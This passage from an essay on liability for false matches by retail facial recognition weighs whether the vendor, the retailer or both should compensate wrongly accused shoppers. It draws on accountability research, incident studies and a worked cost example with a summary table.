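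Critics reply that this puts the blame on whoever happens to be nearest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how workers with little control over an automated system absorb the blame when it fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash, which protects the technology's reputation at the expense of their own. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed the operators, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. A guard who has to find one customer in a supermarket from a close-up of a face is in a similar position.

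This argument defends the guard well but not the guard's employer, because the retailer decides how many people work at the door and whether they may eject somebody because of an alert alone. The retailer can also pay the shopper without punishing a guard who followed instructions. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Some guards do have control, and one who receives two clear pictures and doesn't look at them has made an ordinary mistake.

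The retailer also controls the photographs and accusations that its staff add to the watchlist. That argument works well for a retailer with its own list, but less well for a shop that receives alerts about other shops' entries and can't see the evidence behind them. Defenders of the argument could reply that the shop didn't have to subscribe to a list it can't check, and that it could tell staff to watch people enrolled by other shops but not eject them. This is a fair reply, though the shop would then get less from a service whose main attraction is other shops' entries.

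Finally, the shopper knows which shop the mistake happened in. If the retailer always paid compensation, the shopper would have one obvious place to claim it, and the retailer could recover the money from the vendor when the software was at fault.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, give good reason to doubt that the retailer could recover its losses from the vendor. They study AI services that pass through several firms. A large provider depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on the provider for an essential part of its business. The provider can therefore impose its terms, disclaim liability and keep control of the technology. If the law puts the duties on the customer, it may shield the firm that built the product.

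A retailer can refuse to buy a vendor's system, but that threat only influences the vendor if the retailer is a large chain. Making only the retailer liable therefore works better the bigger the retailer is.

### The case for the vendor

The vendor starts with more knowledge of the software than the shop does, and it may see errors across thousands of shops, while a shop sees them one at a time. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) offers some indirect support for this. It matched 1,901 AI incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator. Companies that had supplied the AI system had already warned investors of that type of risk in 58% of cases, compared with 24% for companies that had only used it.

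Suppliers may therefore understand the risks better, but there are other explanations. Companies that only use AI may cover its risks with general warnings, and five very large technology companies account for three-quarters of the incidents. Warnings to investors are also weak evidence of what a small vendor knows about a shop in Cardiff.

The vendor usually doesn't know what happens in the shop after its software issues an alert. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". A firm can generally identify its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but can't see what happens beyond them. The retailer, in turn, can't see how the software was built or tested. But the vendor could learn more with little effort by requiring the retailer's staff to record how each alert turned out. If it chooses not to, it shouldn't be able to use its lack of knowledge as a defence.

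The vendor also chooses the product's default settings, what an alert shows and whether the software accepts a blurred photograph. Vendors can answer that their customers are free to change the settings. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a similar response from the developer of a hospital program for predicting sepsis. When the program made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could tailor it to their own practice.

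That answer is convincing only if retailers can tell which settings are safe. A vendor that offers a very low threshold without publishing the error rate at that setting shares responsibility for the result. If the vendor gave a clear warning and the retailer lowered the threshold anyway, the retailer bears most of the responsibility.

Another argument for vendor liability is that the vendor can spread the cost over all its customers. As with an accuracy guarantee, careful shops might then pay for careless ones. The vendor could suspend shops with bad records or charge them more, as motor insurers do with drivers. But it can't easily judge whether a guard spoke quietly to a customer or shouted across the tills, so the case for holding only the vendor responsible for the conduct of shop staff is weak.

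### The case for both

The third position is to hold both the vendor and the retailer liable, by extending a rule that data protection law already applies to firms that share responsibility for a breach. The shopper could recover the whole loss from either firm, and the firms would then divide the cost between themselves.

The main reason for this approach is what philosophers call the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, it can be impossible to attribute it to any one of them. In *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), Nissenbaum identified this problem as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The others are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without accepting liability for it. Nissenbaum and three colleagues applied the same four barriers to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic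 Society* (2022).

All four have close parallels in shops. Vendors say that no software is perfect, and many disclaim liability for its errors. Matt Arnold says a member of staff at Sainsbury's told him that the AI had identified him. The companies have then disagreed about which of them was at fault, or said nothing about it.

One argument for holding both firms responsible is that one firm's fault doesn't cancel the other's. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating responsibility by each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without reducing the responsibility of the business that uses the system. One objection is that people who share blame in a general way often don't feel responsible. This is less of a problem if either firm might have to pay the full amount.

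A more troubling objection is that a firm with a small part in the mistake could end up paying for all of it, especially if the other firm is bankrupt. This is somewhat unfair, but otherwise the shopper would bear the loss, despite having no say in the firms' arrangement. The vendor and retailer chose to do business together and could have checked each other's insurance.

A firm that can prove it played no part in a false match should pay nothing, as data protection law already allows. Cobbe and colleagues accept that some firms in a supply chain provide only supporting services that don't meaningfully affect the outcome. A company that merely stores the vendor's files, for instance, shouldn't have to compensate anyone.

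Legal disputes over their shares would also be expensive for the firms, but they could avoid most of that cost by agreeing on a formula in advance. According to a review of Cobbe and colleagues' article, published in the legal journal Jotwell, the problem of many hands has also prompted calls for strict liability, under which a firm pays even if it was careful. That would save the cost of proving carelessness, though the firms would still need a way to divide the payment.

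### What firms do after something goes wrong

Records of past incidents suggest that firms rarely volunteer to take responsibility. Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly news reports. The database's editors had tagged a response to only 48 of them. Of the 163 reports the editors tagged as responses, only five were official statements from a company that had built or used the system. Others included remarks to journalists or regulators, in which companies often blamed a customer or another firm. Allmendinger and colleagues also found that companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in their sample.

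Shop customers belong to a group that Richards and colleagues call "participants", people whom AI harms while they are doing something else. The developer was a third party in 25% of cases involving this group and impossible to identify in 32%. A shopper who can't find out who made the software is therefore in a common position.

In the same study, however, incidents in which one company had both built and used the system made up 45% of the total but only 33% of those with a response. If the number of firms were the whole problem, these companies should have responded more often, because they had nobody else to blame. The database is not a representative sample, so the difference may mean little. Still, several of the more substantial responses came after pressure from courts or regulators. Police in Detroit, for example, changed how they used facial recognition after three false arrests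 and a successful lawsuit.

Hiring software provides evidence of how a vendor and its customer can both fail to take responsibility for a fault. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and laws on programs that screen job applicants. Employers are legally liable for discrimination but often can't inspect the vendor's software. Vendors control the software but know little about how each employer uses it. So the employer has the duty to correct a fault, the vendor has the technical power to correct it, and neither has to coordinate with the other.

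New York City's law on automated hiring shows what can happen when all the duties fall on the vendor's customer, in this case the employer. Employers must get a yearly audit for bias, but vendors can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. One study found that only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. Some of the others may have been outside the law's scope, so vendors' secrecy may not explain all the missing reports.

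Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if every firm cooperated, none could see enough to audit the whole system. That seems too pessimistic for shops. An ejected shopper knows at once that something has gone wrong, unlike a rejected applicant, who may never learn that software was involved. The vendor's and retailer's records together are then usually enough to show which kind of error it was.

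### What the precautions cost

An invented example shows how the choice of who pays affects what the firms do. Suppose facial recognition wrongly identifies 1,000 shoppers a year, and each suffers distress, lost time and damaged reputation valued at £500 on average. The total harm is £500,000 a year.

The vendor can improve the software for £20,000 a year, which removes 60% of the harm. That leaves £200,000 of harm, so the total cost is £220,000. The retailer can instead spend £100,000 on better checks by its staff, which removes 80% of the harm. That leaves £100,000 of harm, so the total cost is £200,000.

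If both firms act, the vendor's fix reduces the harm to £200,000 and the retailer's checks remove 80% of that, leaving £40,000. Adding the £120,000 spent on precautions brings the total to £160,000, the lowest of all the options. The vendor's precaution is much cheaper, but a judge who looked only for a single cheapest cost avoider would miss the best result.

Suppose that every shopper receives full compensation and that the firms make no deal with each other. If the retailer pays all the compensation, it will introduce the checks, because they save it £400,000. The vendor then pays nothing for false alerts, so it has no financial reason to fix the software. If the vendor pays all the compensation, it will fix the software, but the retailer won't pay for the checks.

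Making each firm pay half doesn't solve the problem. The vendor will fix the software, since even half the savings exceed the £20,000 cost. After that, the retailer's checks would prevent another £160,000 of harm, but the retailer won't carry them out because they cost £100,000 and would save it only £80,000.

A different fixed split could work, but only if the retailer's share were between 62.5% and 66.7%, and a court is unlikely to find such a narrow range in advance. It is better to divide the cost according to what each firm failed to do. If a firm that skips its precaution must pay for all the remaining harm, and the firms split that cost equally when both have taken precautions, each has a good reason to take its own.

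| Who pays the compensation | Vendor fixes the software | Retailer adds checks | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer | No | Yes | £200,000 |
| The vendor | Yes | No | £220,000 |
| Each pays half | Yes | No | £220,000 |
| Whichever skipped its precaution; half each if both acted | Yes | Yes | £160,000 |

Economists have studied many such rules. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998) covers rules under which one party pays the full cost, several share it, or some pay more than 100% of it. In the example, both firms would also act if each had to pay for the full remaining harm, one to the shopper and the other as a fine. But together they would then pay twice for the harm from every mistake, and might give up a system worth having.

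In the example, the checks work as well after the software fix as before it. In practice they may not, because the remaining false alerts will tend to involve the closest lookalikes. If staff caught fewer than 60% of these alerts, the checks alone would be cheaper than both precautions together.

It also assumes that every misidentified shopper gets compensation. If only one in ten did, the checks would save at most £40,000 a year in payments, so no firm would spend £100,000 on them under any of the three positions. Getting more shoppers to claim may therefore matter more than deciding which firm pays.

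### When a contract fills the gap

If the retailer pays all the compensation, it still faces £100,000 of claims after introducing its checks. The vendor's fix costs £20,000 and would cut those claims to £40,000, so both firms would gain if the retailer paid the vendor between £20,000 and £60,000 for it. If the vendor pays all the compensation, it could similarly offer the retailer between £100,000 and £160,000 for the checks, perhaps as a discount.

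With a good contract, the vendor and the retailer reach the cheapest result whichever of them is liable. But Calabresi and Melamed stress that this requires perfect knowledge and costless negotiation, neither of which exists in practice.

The retailer may not know that the vendor could fix the software. If the vendor pays for guards to check alerts, it can't be sure they do so without records of outcomes or test alerts with known mismatches.

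The fix is also harder to fund when the shops are small. Suppose the 1,000 false alerts are spread evenly over 100 shops, and each shop pays for its own mistakes. The fix would save each shop £600 a year, so no shop would pay £20,000 for it, and each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. The vendor could add £300 to every subscription and make a profit, but only if the shops believed the improvement was real.

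Calabresi and Melamed suggest that when nobody is sure who can avoid a harm most cheaply, the cost should go to whoever can most easily strike a deal with the party that can. A supermarket chain with a legal department can negotiate with its vendor directly. For independent shops, the vendor is probably better placed, because it already writes the contract they all sign and can add a duty to check alerts for all of them at once.

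The contract should also cover repairs. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that hiring contracts state who must correct each kind of fault, by when, and at whose expense. A facial recognition contract could do the same for a bad photograph or a match threshold set too low, which would help even if no shopper ever made a claim.

### Three errors under each position

Suppose a vendor sets a low match threshold, the software mistakes a woman for a listed shoplifter who resembles her, and a guard ejects her after a glance at the pictures. If only the retailer pays, it will train its guards, but the vendor may leave the threshold low, and the software will then keep flagging lookalikes. If only the vendor pays, it will probably raise the threshold, but the guards can keep ejecting people after only a glance. The case for making both responsible is strongest here, because each firm made a separate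 mistake and either could have prevented the harm. The vendor should probably pay more if it chose the threshold, and less if the retailer lowered it against advice.

Next, suppose the software correctly recognises a man whom another shop has falsely accused of theft. "The retailer should pay" is now ambiguous, because one retailer made the accusation and a different one threw him out because of it.

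The shop that made the accusation should bear most of the responsibility, because it had the footage and could have checked it. A vendor that only supplied the matching software did nothing wrong. But a vendor that runs the shared list and promises to review its entries should bear part of the responsibility if it accepted the accusation without adequate evidence. The shop that ejected the man could not have known that the accusation was false, but it should still be held responsible for how its staff treated him and for any decision to eject people without first-hand evidence.

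Finally, if the alert is correct but the guard stops the wrong person, the retailer is responsible on almost any view. The vendor shares responsibility only if its alert made the mistake likely, for instance by giving a guard deep inside the store just a close-up of a face.

This last case is a problem for the view that both firms should always be fully liable. A vendor whose alert was correct and clear would have to pay a shopper it had no part in harming, at least until it recovered the money from the retailer. Letting the vendor escape liability by proving it was not at fault would solve that, but a shopper who had sued only the vendor would then have to start again against the retailer.

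A sensible compromise would make the retailer liable to the shopper whenever its staff act on an alert, and the vendor liable too unless it can show that it did not contribute to the mistake. The shopper would then always have at least one party to claim against. Retailers might object that they would pay first for software faults they could not have found, but they could reasonably demand an indemnity from the vendor. A law could give small shops that right so that they would not have to negotiate it.

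Elish offers a useful comparison for deciding when an employee deserves blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses when technicians typed commands quickly. The screen wrongly indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose. The technicians' only sign of the overdose was patients' reports of pain, and the blame went to the manufacturer. A guard can usually see more than those technicians could, because the customer is present. But a guard cannot tell that an accusation from another shop is false, and should not be blamed for believing it.

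### Whether some uses should stop

All three positions assume that a shop may scan its customers as long as somebody pays for the mistakes. Calabresi and Melamed call this a liability rule, under which one party may override another's right by paying a sum that the state sets. They also describe two stronger kinds of protection. Under a property rule, the shop would need each customer's agreement at a price the customer accepted. If the right were inalienable, the shop could not scan customers even with their agreement.

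Cobbe and colleagues describe a newer body of work in which researchers ask whether certain automated systems should exist at all before asking how to improve them. In long-standing research on surveillance, some researchers also argue for giving up technologies that sort and profile people.

There are good reasons to apply this thinking to shops. Money can't undo the search of an 11-year-old girl in front of other people. Compensation for false alerts also does nothing for the much larger number of innocent customers who are scanned without incident but may object to being scanned. A profitable chain might treat the payments as a running cost.

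A complete ban would also harm people. If the estimates from New Zealand are roughly right, shop staff would face more assaults and abuse without facial recognition. Guards who rely on memory also throw out the wrong people, and nobody logs those mistakes. These points strongly support allowing the technology where staff face serious violence, but they give much less support to putting someone on a watchlist over 39p worth of paracetamol.

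The cost example supports a similar conclusion without relying on rights. Even with both precautions, the system costs £160,000 a year, excluding the cameras. If it prevents only £100,000 worth of theft and violence a year, switching it off is the best precaution.

The retailer should decide which of its shops use facial recognition, because it knows how much crime each one has. It will decide badly if others bear the consequences of its mistakes. This is a good reason to make the retailer pay part of the compensation even when the software was mainly at fault, and not to excuse firms completely because they were careful. A careful retailer that paid nothing could install the cameras even in shops with little crime, and more customers would be wrongly accused with each shop it added.

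Large payouts may sometimes end a use of facial recognition that no regulator has banned. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved its $650 million settlement of a privacy case in Illinois, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, though the timing doesn't prove that the settlement caused the decision. British shoppers are unlikely to win anything comparable, because awards are small and there is no easy way to sue together. For a use that is clearly not worth its harm, such as showing suspects' faces on a screen above the tills, a ban would be quicker and more certain than waiting for enough shoppers to sue.
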